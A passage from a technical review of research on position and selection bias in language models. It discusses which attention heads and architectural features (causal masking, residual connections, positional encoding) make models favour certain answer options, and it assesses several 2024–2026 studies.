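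A task with two labels gives a clearer comparison. The model read one positive and one negative example, then judged whether a new text was positive or negative. Head 16.29 attended much more to the last example in either order, so it favoured whichever label came last. Head 16.19, in the same layer, gave the two examples almost equal attention on average. On individual texts, however, it usually attended more to the example with the right label, and its attention alone identified the right answer for 35 of 40 texts. Reversing the examples distinguished the biased head from the useful one, which an attention plot from one prompt could not have done.

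Many heads may have a fixed preference for one option. Tulchinskii and colleagues added two options that are never correct to every question, which makes such heads easier to detect. With four options, a head that always chooses the last one scores 25%, the same as a head that chooses at random. With six, the random head scores about 17%, while the head that always chooses the last option scores nearly zero because that option is never correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads that always chose the same option usually chose the last one.

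To correct the model, *UniBias* sets the biased heads and value vectors to zero. It chooses the thresholds by trying many combinations on 20 labelled examples per class and keeping the one that makes the average label scores most even. This needs no change to the model's weights and adds no computation once the search is finished. The search directly aims for even scores, however, so even scores afterwards would be poor evidence that it found the source of the bias. Accuracy on other questions is a better test:

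| Llama-2-7B, one worked example per class | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 51.9% | 41.7% |
| Biased value vectors removed | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Biased heads removed | 53.0% | 44.7% |
| Both removed | 53.1% | 44.8% |

Attention heads seem to matter more here than in GPT-2 because they account for almost all of the improvement from removing the biased parts. This comparison applies only to the parts that met the criteria. The gains are modest, and in Llama-2-13B they are close to zero, at 0.3 points on ARC and 0.02 on MMLU. Averaged over all 12 test sets, most of which are not multiple-choice exams, accuracy rose by about three points in both models. Removing the biased parts also made Llama-2-7B less sensitive to the choice of worked examples on MMLU, where the standard deviation across five choices fell from 2.25 points to 0.24.

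The researchers also removed one fixed set of heads that the search had often flagged on different tasks. Llama-2-7B then scored 44.2% on MMLU, close to the result of a separate search. This suggests that some of the heads have a similar effect on many tasks, although a comparison with removing the same number of random heads would be useful.

### Choosing between two companies

Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, asked Qwen2.5 models which of two large American companies was the better investment, a question with no right answer. They used all 306 ordered pairs of 18 companies, so each pair appeared in both orders, and ten criteria such as growth or risk. The models had to reply with a stock ticker and the options had no letters, so a preference for the first or second company could not come from label bias.

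Qwen2.5-1.5B strongly favoured whichever company came first. In the default setting, a company's probability was typically 62 to 83 points higher when it was listed first than when listed second, depending on the criterion. The difference was 23 to 83 points in the 7B model and close to zero for most criteria in the 14B model, although it was 28 points for questions about risk.

Dimino and colleagues first looked for the layers involved by applying the final matrix to the residual stream at every layer and token. They compared the scores of the first token in each company's ticker. The largest differences were mostly in layers 12 to 24 of the two smaller models and layers 32 to 48 of the largest. Like other uses of the logit lens, this attributes the bias to certain layers but does not show that those layers cause it. Before the end of the prompt, the final matrix also predicts the next word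 of the question, which may have little to do with the eventual answer.

The researchers conclude from the tickers' ranks at each layer that the 7B model slightly favours the second company, yet its answers strongly favour the first on every criterion. They define the rank difference as the first ticker's rank minus the second's, with the highest logit ranked first. A negative value therefore means that the first company is ahead, but they describe it as the second being ahead, which may partly explain the conflict.

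They then set each attention head to zero in turn and measured the change in the gap between the tickers' logits. They list five heads in the 1.5B model (16.0, 17.3, 21.9, 21.11 and 22.4), five in the 7B model (0.7, 17.27, 18.9, 18.25 and 23.10) and 13 in the 14B model, all in layers 25 to 36. They call these "universal positional bias heads" because the heads recur across criteria and across two wordings of the question. Of all the heads flagged for either wording, only 40% to 46% were flagged for both.

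Zeroing a head measures its causal effect on the first company's lead over the second. That lead depends on the model's preference between the companies as well as on their order. Suppose one head adds 1 to whichever company comes first, while another adds 2 to Nvidia over Tesla. The position head changes the lead by 1 in both orders. The Nvidia head changes it by 2 when Nvidia comes first and by −2 when Tesla does. These effects average to zero, so a researcher who averages the signed effects over both orders will find only the position head. Counting how often a head's effect exceeds 1.5 would instead pick out only the Nvidia head.

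Dimino and colleagues selected heads that scored above the 90th percentile and looked for those that recurred. Their lists could include heads that reflect a preference between companies, unless they averaged each pair's signed scores over both orders before selecting heads. They did not remove the listed heads together or test whether removing them made the choice depend less on order. The study is good evidence of position bias in the models' answers, but for these reasons it is much weaker evidence about which heads cause it.

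### Whether the studies find the same heads

| Study | What its search picks out | Evidence from removing the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Heads whose output changes with the option symbols | Smaller gaps between symbol sets, but lower MMLU accuracy with A to D |
| *UniBias* | Heads that favour a label by a steady amount | Slightly higher accuracy on ARC and MMLU |
| Dimino and colleagues | Heads that affect the gap between two tickers | One head at a time, measured only by that gap |

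Path patching and *UniBias* probably found different kinds of head, even though both studies used Llama-2-7B. Head 18.31 attends most to the label that the model chooses, so its output should change from question to question. The low-variance test would therefore tend to exclude it. A head that always promotes "A" would pass that test but could fall below the path-patching cutoff. Measuring how much 18.31 adds to each letter as the right answer moves would show whether it also has a fixed preference.

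The trouble with Roman numerals may begin earlier than head 18.31. In Llama-2-7B, Tulchinskii and colleagues found that select-and-copy heads such as 14.20 and 14.24 were good at identifying the right option. When the researchers changed the option symbols on a simple word-matching task, the model's four best heads became less accurate, although head 12.0 stayed stable. The best heads in Llama-3-8B were much more stable, and its accuracy on MMLU varied by only 1.6 points between symbol sets. The researchers scored the heads at the line breaks after the options, not at the labels, and layer 14 comes before nearly all the heads that path patching identified. Yang and colleagues held all other heads fixed when they patched one, so their method could easily miss a cause that works through later heads.

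Dimino and colleagues list head 21.11 of Qwen2.5-1.5B as a source of position bias in the instruction-tuned model, while Tulchinskii and colleagues list it among the heads that most reliably identify the right option. Both could be correct, because a head that selects the strongest option also passes on any advantage that earlier layers give to the first option. Setting the head to zero would then weaken both the bias and the model's ability to choose by content. Patching the head's queries and keys separately, on prompts with the same two options in both orders, would show whether the advantage comes from the options' own vectors or from the last token.

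## How causal masking and positional encoding favour some positions

The order of the options can affect a transformer's output even before any attention head has learned to favour particular positions. The causal mask lets tokens in the last option attend to all the earlier options, while tokens in the first option can't attend to any of the others. Several theories use this asymmetry to calculate how much each position in a prompt should influence the output, and the better ones fit trained models fairly well. But to explain selection bias, they would also need to establish that a model tends to choose the option with the most influence, and none does.

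### Early tokens have more routes to the output

Suppose a model with no positional encoding processes four tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens the causal mask allows. In the first layer, token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the first two tokens, token 3 gives 1/3 to each of the first three, and token 4 gives 1/4 to each of the four.

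In the second layer, the last token again averages four vectors, but these are now mixtures. The vector at token 1 still contains only token 1, while the vector at token 2 is half token 1, and so on. The share of token 1 in the last token's new vector is therefore

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.52$$

By the same arithmetic, tokens 2, 3 and 4 contribute 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. These values don't depend on the tokens' content. Token 1 contributes the most because its information can reach the last token's vector through any of the four tokens, while token 4's can reach it only through token 4 itself.

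Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this result. They multiply the attention weights of successive layers:

$$P^{(t)} = A^{(t)} A^{(t-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Here $A^{(t)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $t$, and the entry $P_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s vector that comes from input token $j$. The softmax function never gives an allowed token zero weight, so every layer moves some of the remaining share to token 1. Token 1 never loses any, because it can attend only to itself. As layers are added, its share approaches 1, regardless of the text. In the four-token example, it reaches 0.92 after five layers.

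Trained models with dozens of layers use more than the first token of a prompt, so they do not behave like this. The proof covers networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections.

### The residual connection protects the last token

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a token keeps part of what it already had. A simple way to include this is to let attention supply a share $\lambda$ of each new vector and the old vector supply the rest:

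$$R = (1 - \lambda) I + \lambda A$$

where $I$ leaves every token unchanged. With $\lambda$ at one half and two layers, a quarter of the last token's vector skips attention both times, half goes through attention once, and a quarter goes through it twice. Token 1 then contributes ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.52, or about 0.26. The other rows in this table extend the calculation to eight layers:

| Layers | Attention's share per layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
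|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | one half | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 8 | one half | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 8 | one tenth | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

With two layers and attention contributing a half share in each, both ends have more influence than the middle. This resembles the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models use information at the start and end of a long text better than information in the middle. Psychologists call the advantage of early items primacy and the advantage of late items recency. With eight layers, a half share makes the first token dominate again, but a share of one tenth keeps the influence of both ends high. Predictions for a real model therefore depend heavily on how much attention contributes in each layer.

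Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured this share in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each layer, they compared the size of the residual stream $x$ with that of the attention output $a$:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert x + a \rVert + \lVert a \rVert - \lVert x \rVert}{2\,\lVert x + a \rVert}$$

They used these shares to predict how much each position in a 256-token text influences the output. To measure the actual influence, they calculated how strongly a small change to each input vector would change the probability of the predicted next token. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, which means that the predicted influence would have to move by an average of 9% of the text's length to match the measured influence. The distance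 was 0.62 when they left out the residual connection and 0.60 when they fixed the share at one half.

The result also held for a larger change, when Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced one input vector at a time with zeros. The average distance was then 0.10. They also multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. Weaker attention should move influence from the start of the text towards the end, and stronger attention should do the opposite. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. In BLOOM-7B1, weakening attention lowered the first 26 tokens' share of influence by 0.7 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.2.

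This is good evidence that the theory combines the layers correctly, but it doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Half of the models use rotary encoding, and for these the researchers had to build their predictions from the trained models' attention patterns, averaged over real text. The other half use ALiBi, which lowers attention scores by a fixed amount for each token of distance. For these the researchers could leave out content entirely, but they still took the shares $\lambda$ from the trained models. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calls their argument partly circular for this reason.

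Chowdhury avoided the problem by measuring influence in a network with random weights. Random queries match all keys about equally well, so attention is nearly even, as in the four-token example. In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, positions at both ends of the input had much more influence than those in the middle. The ranking of positions by influence had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking given by Chowdhury's formula. The trained model kept this U-shape, and the ratio between its highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, compared with about 100 before training.

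Chowdhury also describes the middle of the text as a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks as 1/(H − 1)! in a model with H layers. For 24 layers, this factor is less than 10⁻²², which is hard to reconcile with a measured ratio of 100. The factor applies to routes that pass through attention in every layer. Residual connections also let information skip most layers and pass through attention only once, which gives every position a minimum of influence.

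A causal mask and residual connections don't guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example in which the last token attends almost entirely to the middle one, giving the three tokens shares of 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, similarly conclude that neither the mask nor the residual connection alone forces a U-shape.

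### Positional encoding pulls towards nearby tokens

Rotary encoding turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If a query and key point in similar directions before this rotation, they match best when the tokens are close together. Wu and colleagues show that the attention weight within one layer then falls with distance. Over several layers, the growing number of routes from early tokens works against this. For a token at distance $d$, the combined share after $t$ layers is roughly proportional to

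$$\binom{t+d}{d}\, e^{-c\,d^2\theta^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation per token and $c$ is a positive constant. The first factor counts routes and grows with distance, while the second shrinks with distance. More layers therefore favour earlier tokens, and faster rotation favours later ones.

The balance is easier to calculate for ALiBi. If the penalty is $m$ per token of distance, the most influential token in a model with $t$ layers is about $t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens back. With a penalty of 1, that is about 14 tokens back for 24 layers and 28 for 48 layers.

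The analysis of rotary encoding probably has little bearing on short questions. It focuses on the slowest rotation, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Over 100 tokens, $d^2\theta^2$ is only 0.0001, so unless $c$ is very large, the pull towards nearby tokens is negligible across a list of four short options. Rotary encoding also includes much faster rotations, which could matter over a few tokens, but their effect depends more on what each head has learned.

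Experiments support the idea that the two mechanisms pull in opposite directions. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) reports that causal attention generally favours distant content, while rotary encoding favours nearby content. But removing rotary encoding from Chowdhury's untrained network made almost no difference. Rotating random queries and keys doesn't change how well they match on average, so the pull towards nearby tokens seems to appear only once training has aligned queries and keys.

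*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reports measurements that seem to contradict the claim that depth strengthens primacy. In ten-word windows in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the importance of the last positions grew steadily through the layers, while that of the first positions was small and faded. Scrambling the words hardly changed this pattern, so it depends little on the meaning of the text.

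The difference probably arises because Rahimi and colleagues scored the vector at each position in each layer, whereas the theories describe where the information originally came from. By the later layers, the vector at the last word contains information from the earlier words. In the final layer, all the importance falls on the last position because the model computes its prediction from the vector there, even if much of that prediction depends on the first word.

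### How much of the effect comes from training

Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks on sequences of eight labelled items, followed by an item whose label the network had to find. In the tests, the same item appeared at two positions but only one counted as correct, so a difference in accuracy between the positions showed a preference. When the correct position was random during training, deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly than shallower ones did, whichever positional encoding they used.

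This training did not produce a U-shape. The U-shape appeared only when the training data put the answer in either the first or the last place, and only in networks with a positional encoding. Without one, a causal network learned to favour the first place but not the last. So the mask seems to make a preference for early places easy to learn, while a preference for the last place needs both suitable data and a way to represent position.

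Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, used memory tasks from psychology to test the role of training. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the "running span" task, it had to repeat only the last one to seven items. Some models had to do both.

After training on free recall, the models recalled nearly every item but tended to begin with the first. The training targets were in shuffled order, so training did not reward starting there. When every starting item is equally correct, even a small architectural advantage could determine which one comes first. This tendency is therefore more relevant than recall accuracy to arbitrary choices among options. Models trained on the running span task favoured recent items, as the task required.

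Training on both tasks together produced a U-shaped accuracy curve in the GPT-2 models. Llama-3.2 1B still recalled nearly every item, but started its answers at either end of the list. All three models have a causal mask, so the mask alone doesn't determine how well a model uses the middle of a list.

Salvatore and colleagues also trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time into a running memory, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every input token attend to every other, recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start its recall at any of them. This fits the idea that reading in one direction causes primacy, although the networks differ in other ways too. The routes that Wu and colleagues counted can't explain the recurrent network's primacy, because they run through transformer attention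 layers, which the recurrent network lacks.

Attention sinks may contribute to the primacy effect in the GPT-2 and Llama models. These are early tokens that attract a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers with the strongest sinks by applying dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. This removed the primacy effect and lowered recall across the whole list, but had no significant effect on the running span task. Disrupting attention to other positions had only local effects. The sinks therefore seem to support recall of the list in general, so removing them wouldn't remove the bias alone.

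### Options placed before the passage

The causal mask can also stop a model from combining two parts of a prompt at the tokens where it needs to. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested this on reading-comprehension questions with 21 open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The usual layout puts the passage first, then the question and the options. The reversed layout puts the passage last, so the option tokens cannot attend to it, although the last token of the prompt can still attend to everything.

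| Layout or change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| The same, with attention from options to passage blocked | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| The same, with option vectors copied from the usual layout | 60.5% |
| The same, with the options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

Reversing the layout lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, to about the level with no passage. Giving the models five worked examples recovered only 3.1 points, so unfamiliarity with the layout explains little of the drop. The models could also repeat the options slightly more accurately in the reversed layout, so poor recall of the options does not explain the drop either.

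The gap was only 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, and close to zero in Dream, which generates text by gradually filling in blanks and can attend in both directions within a block. FalconMamba-7B, which reads from left to right but does not use attention, lost 18.5 points, so the problem seems to arise in any design where earlier vectors cannot reflect later text. Ok and Lee also found almost no gap in BERT and similar models, but that is weak evidence because those models seem to have scored close to chance.

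The copying experiment is the best evidence that the option vectors themselves matter, because it gave the options information from the passage without changing the text and recovered 6.0 points. The attention-blocking experiment is weaker evidence because the block probably disrupted the model in other ways too. Accuracy fell to 12 points below the reversed layout, even though the options could still receive some information about the passage through the question.

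The size of the gap also depended on where the right answer was. Reversing the layout lowered scores by 22.4 points when the answer was A, 20.5 when it was B, 19.2 when it was C and 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that D suffers less because it is closest to the passage, but the mask hides the passage from D's tokens as completely as from A's. A simpler explanation is that models choose D more often when they can't use the passage properly, which helps them when D is right. Counting how often they chose each letter would test this.

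The layout still matters in stronger models. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed Google model, scored 87.4% in the usual layout and 75.5% in the reversed one. Written reasoning reduced the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0, presumably because the model writes its reasoning after both the options and the passage and can compare them.

### From influence to choice

The prompt-order study measures accuracy, but most of the theories concern only influence. In the two-layer example with residual connections, the last token has the largest share of influence, 0.39, but in an ordinary multiple-choice prompt that token belongs to "Answer:", not to option D. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, when attention is even, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-last and rises only at the last. The residual connection alone therefore gives the last option no advantage. A preference for it would have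 to come from positional encoding, trained attention or something else.

The first option also isn't the first token, because the question comes before it. It should still have more influence than later options, but how much more depends on how much of each new vector attention supplies. Suppose a ten-layer model has even attention, and the first option ends halfway through a long prompt while the last ends 90% of the way through. By Chowdhury's formula, the end of the first option has about 1.3 times as much influence as the end of the last if attention supplies a tenth of each new vector, and more than 5 times as much if it supplies half.

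More influence doesn't necessarily make the model choose an option. Ignoring the feed-forward layers, the lead of A over B is roughly

$$\text{logit}_A - \text{logit}_B \approx \sum_j P_{nj}\,(w_A - w_B) \cdot u_j$$

Here $n$ is the last token, $P_{nj}$ is the share it draws from token $j$, $u_j$ is the information from token $j$, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the final matrix's rows for the two letters. The theories predict $P_{nj}$, but whether a larger share helps A depends on the sign of the remaining product. If option A is "light" and the model identifies this as a wrong answer to the radiator question, the information from A's tokens should count against A, and a larger share would make the model less likely to choose it. The measurements of influence cannot show whether a larger share helps A, because both the small-change method and the replacement with zeros record the size of an effect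 without its direction.

The causal mask could cause position bias through the heads that select an option. It would do so directly if it raised the first option's score on every question in a head like the decision head that Sun and colleagues studied. To test this, a researcher could show a model the same two options in both orders and measure the head's attention to each. They could then scale the attention outputs by 0.8 and 1.2, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, and check whether the model's rate of choosing the first option changes as the theory predicts.

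The causal mask could also affect choices because the model can compare the last option with the others as it reads it, but reads the first option before seeing any others. The model would then process the options differently even if they had equal influence on the output. We can't tell from this which option would benefit, though, because a comparison could make a later option look better or worse.

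Existing results give little support to a simple link between a position's influence and the model's choice. Wu and colleagues' theory predicts stronger primacy in deeper models, yet Dimino and colleagues found almost no position bias on most criteria in Qwen2.5-14B, which has more layers than the heavily biased 1.5B version. LLaMA-30B did best when the correct answer was at A, and Falcon-40B did best when it was at D, although both have a causal mask. Preferences for letters may explain some of that difference, but if the mask does favour early options, training must often be able to cancel or reverse the effect. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to task performance for future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that influence measures how well a model retrieves information.

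### Whether the bias is unavoidable

The proof in *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) does not establish its conclusion that primacy bias is mathematically unavoidable in any model that has a causal mask and generates text one token at a time. One reason is that its definition of primacy bias is too broad. The paper counts a model as having this bias if reversing the model's input changes the probability of some output, so a model that always preferred the last option would qualify.

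The proof also assumes most of its conclusion. One assumption is that the output depends on both the content of tokens and their position, which already makes it likely that some change of order will affect the output. This part of the argument relies little on the causal mask.

A lemma that relies more on the mask states that earlier positions always receive more total attention than later ones. The proof adds up the attention each position receives from itself and all later tokens, then subtracts one position's total from another's. This step is valid only if later tokens attend equally to both positions, which the assumptions don't require. Suppose token 2 gives 0.1 of its attention to token 1 and 0.9 to itself, and token 3 gives 0.1 to token 1, 0.8 to token 2 and 0.1 to itself. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so it receives 1.2 in total, while token 2 receives 1.7 despite coming later.

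A causal mask doesn't force a model's choice to depend on the order of the options. A model could score each option using only the question and that option's own text, then choose the highest score at the last token. Reordering the options would then never change the chosen text, except perhaps in a tie. Such a model would do badly on questions that require comparing options, and ordinary training may not produce one.

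*Bias by Necessity* also argues that removing the bias exactly is impractical, because averaging a model's answers over every order of $n$ items takes $n!$ runs. Four options need only 24 runs, which is practical for many purposes, but ten need more than 3.6 million. This result applies only to averaging, and the paper accepts that changing the mask could avoid the extra runs. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* gives a proof that changing the mask and the assigned positions can make the output independent of the order of chosen parts of the prompt.

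In the paper's experiments with language models, the researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, numerical questions with an irrelevant number placed in one of eight sentences. They report that a curve in which the number's effect declines from the first sentence to the last explained 89% of the variation. This is evidence that an early number can affect an estimate more than a late one. The experiments did not test choices between options, however, and a model could show this effect and still choose the same option in every order.

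## Which positions models favour, and the effect of more options, scale and reasoning

When a list of options is long, models choose the early ones far too often. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open models between 5 and 160 numbered options and asked for the number of the right one. One of their tasks was medical diagnosis, based on the MIMIC hospital records. The right answers were equally common in every part of the list, so a model that was always right would pick from each fifth of it 20% of the time. With 160 options, three models divided their choices like this:

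| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

When Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering, so that the first option had the highest number, the models still favoured the top of the list. They therefore favoured early positions rather than low numbers. The 2023 finding that labels matter more than positions came from questions with four or five options and may not hold for lists this long.

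Models also tend to favour the start when there are four options. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found that models generally did best on MMLU when the right answer came first. When the models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, most did best with the relevant document at either end. A mechanism that favours both ends, such as the U-shaped influence in some theories of causal masking, would therefore explain the document results better than the multiple-choice ones. The document pattern also depends on the length of the prompt. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the advantage of the start weakens sharply once the input fills more than half of a model's context window.

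### Attention and choice do not match

Models can favour early options without attending to them more. Lin and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, where the options are passages and the model has to find the relevant one. With 80 options, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini attended more to later options, but both chose early options too often. In several other settings, attention shifted towards the end of the list as it grew longer, while the models' choices shifted towards the start.

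This is a serious problem for explanations that infer a model's preference from its overall attention, but attention could still be the cause. A whole model's attention profile combines many heads, most of which do something other than choose an option. A strong preference for early options in one influential head, like 17.24 in Llama-3 8B, would barely show in a total over 1,024 heads.

Attention weights also don't show whether the information a head copies from an option makes the model more or less likely to choose it. To test whether attention causes the preference, researchers would have to patch the attention weights of particular heads, using prompts that list the same options in different orders. They would also need to run this test on heads that have been called biased because of their attention patterns alone.

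### Why late answers lose

Lin and colleagues also kept the wrong options fixed and inserted the right one at different places. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right option less often the later it came, especially in longer lists. Some stronger models chose it slightly more often again when it came at the very end. Before each insertion, the researchers noted which wrong option had the highest score. The model still chose that wrong option more often when the right one came later.

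They describe this as an early preference that is hard for later options to overturn. But the same thing would happen if an option's score simply fell with its place in the list, because a late right answer would then lose more often to whichever option was leading. Keeping the right answer in place and moving the leading wrong option past it could separate the two explanations. The wrong option's success rate should change gradually if scores fall gradually with place, but abruptly when the two options change order if the model forms an early preference that is hard to overturn.

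The number of options matters partly because the right answer's lead shrinks as options are added. Lin and colleagues scored each option by the log-probability of its number, averaged over tokens, and compared the right option with the best wrong one. As the number of options rose from 5 to 160, the right option's lead fell from 0.57 to −0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.97 to 0.80 in Qwen3-30B. A constant advantage for early options would decide more questions as these leads shrank, so the bias could grow even if the position preference stayed the same.

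Prompt length seems to matter less than the number of options. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA by no more than 2 points, although it lowered accuracy on the diagnosis task by up to 8.5 points. Going from 5 to 160 options on HotpotQA lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 62.2%. The control isn't perfect, because the filler was one short passage repeated many times and the prompts with 160 options were longer still, at 14,000 to 19,000 tokens.

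If option order causes many of the errors, shuffling the options should prevent some of them. Lin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose from several shuffled versions of each list, then choose again among the options it had picked. With 160 options on HotpotQA, this raised accuracy from 57.5% to 76.5%. Splitting the list into groups and having the model choose among the group winners gave 71.0%. However, when they repeated the shuffling method with five random seeds, using the same model, task and number of options, accuracy averaged 54.4%, below the original 57.5%, so the benefit of shuffling is uncertain.

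### Finding an item by its place

Longer lists also make it harder for a model to use an item's place to find it. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied prompts like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" A model could answer in three ways:

- **Positional:** it works out that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the food or drink from that clause.
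- **Lexical:** it looks for the clause that contains "Tim" and retrieves what goes with him.
- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer that leads straight back to the word "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is useful because of the causal mask. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain information about tea, but the vector at "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim". The pointer is then copied to the question, and later layers use it to retrieve "Tim".

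To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the vector at this prompt's last token into the run on the first prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector encodes "second clause", the model should answer "jam", which is second in the first prompt. If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it points to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

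With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism almost fully controlled Gemma-2-2B's answers at the start and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of them. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the right place, so the model had a rough idea of the position but not an exact one. The researchers summarised this in a formula for the score of the item in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

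Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the three mechanisms point to, and each square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ is greatest for clauses in the middle. The other two terms are spikes, with weights that depend on the clause. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between this formula's predictions and the model's output probabilities was 0.95. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every clause the same probability.

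The lexical and reflexive mechanisms make up for imprecise positional information. The model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last in its clause and on the reflexive one when it comes first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same overall pattern in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, although the positional mechanism worked better in the larger Qwen models. As the number of clauses grew, the positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle of the list.

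The experiments did not include multiple-choice questions, so applying the result to option choice is an inference. An option's label comes before its text, just as "Tim" comes before "tea". If the same rule holds, a model would find the label mainly by the option's position, with help from a pointer stored in the option's text. This agrees with evidence that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B first work out a position and then look up the letter there. The rule could also explain why, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the line break after an option can restore the option's original letter after the labels change.

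With four options, the position should be fairly exact. With 100, a model that correctly identified option 50 might still answer 48 or 53. But these errors would fall on both sides of the right answer rather than cluster in the first fifth of the list. An imprecise position would also make the middle hardest, whereas in Lin and colleagues' experiments right answers were generally harder to find the further down the list they were. So this mechanism may explain some of the lost accuracy, but it doesn't explain the preference for early options. Plotting the distance between the chosen and the right option would show how much it contributes.

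Stronger models also have trouble with position. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that models are much worse at finding an item by counting from the end of a list than from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave the wrong line when asked for the second-to-last line of a two-line code snippet. This may be because the model has to work out which line "second-to-last" refers to, which it doesn't need to do when answering a multiple-choice question.

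### When models write the questions

Models can favour certain answer positions even when they write the questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten language models to write four-option questions and mark the right answers. On school subjects, Llama-3.1-8B put the right answer at A 47.9% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so 13.4% of the time and preferred B and C. Nearly all the models rarely used D. Letters evidently reduced the preference for the first position in this task, since nine of the ten models put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters. DeepSeek-Reasoner's share rose from 28.5% to 55.2%.

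Tang and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict the right answer's letter from the model's vectors while it was still writing the question. In every model tested, the classifiers did better than always guessing the most common letter. The model may have already chosen a place for the answer, but a simpler explanation is that the classifiers could predict the letter from earlier answers or the subject. The prompt asked for 40 questions at a time and, in the main experiment, told the model to balance the letters, so if the last few answers were A and B, the next was more likely to be C or D. The vectors may contain those earlier answers. The subject also helps predict the letter, since most of the models tended to put the right answer at A in mathematics.

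Tang and colleagues got better evidence by changing the vectors. They took 200 questions that Llama-3.2-3B had written with the answer at A. They calculated the average difference between the model's vectors for questions with answers at B and at A, and added a multiple of it near the end of each question. This moved the answer to B in 22.2% of cases, compared with 8% to 10% for random vectors of the same length.

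The added vector therefore affects the answer's position, but also other things. One question about the world's largest desert became a question about the largest continent, with Asia at B. In another case, the question and options stayed the same, but the model marked a wrong option as correct. Tang and colleagues accept that these results don't establish explicit planning. A model answering a question also reads it before the options, so the question could conceivably bias the model towards a position before it reaches them, but their experiments don't test this.

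### Whether larger models are less biased

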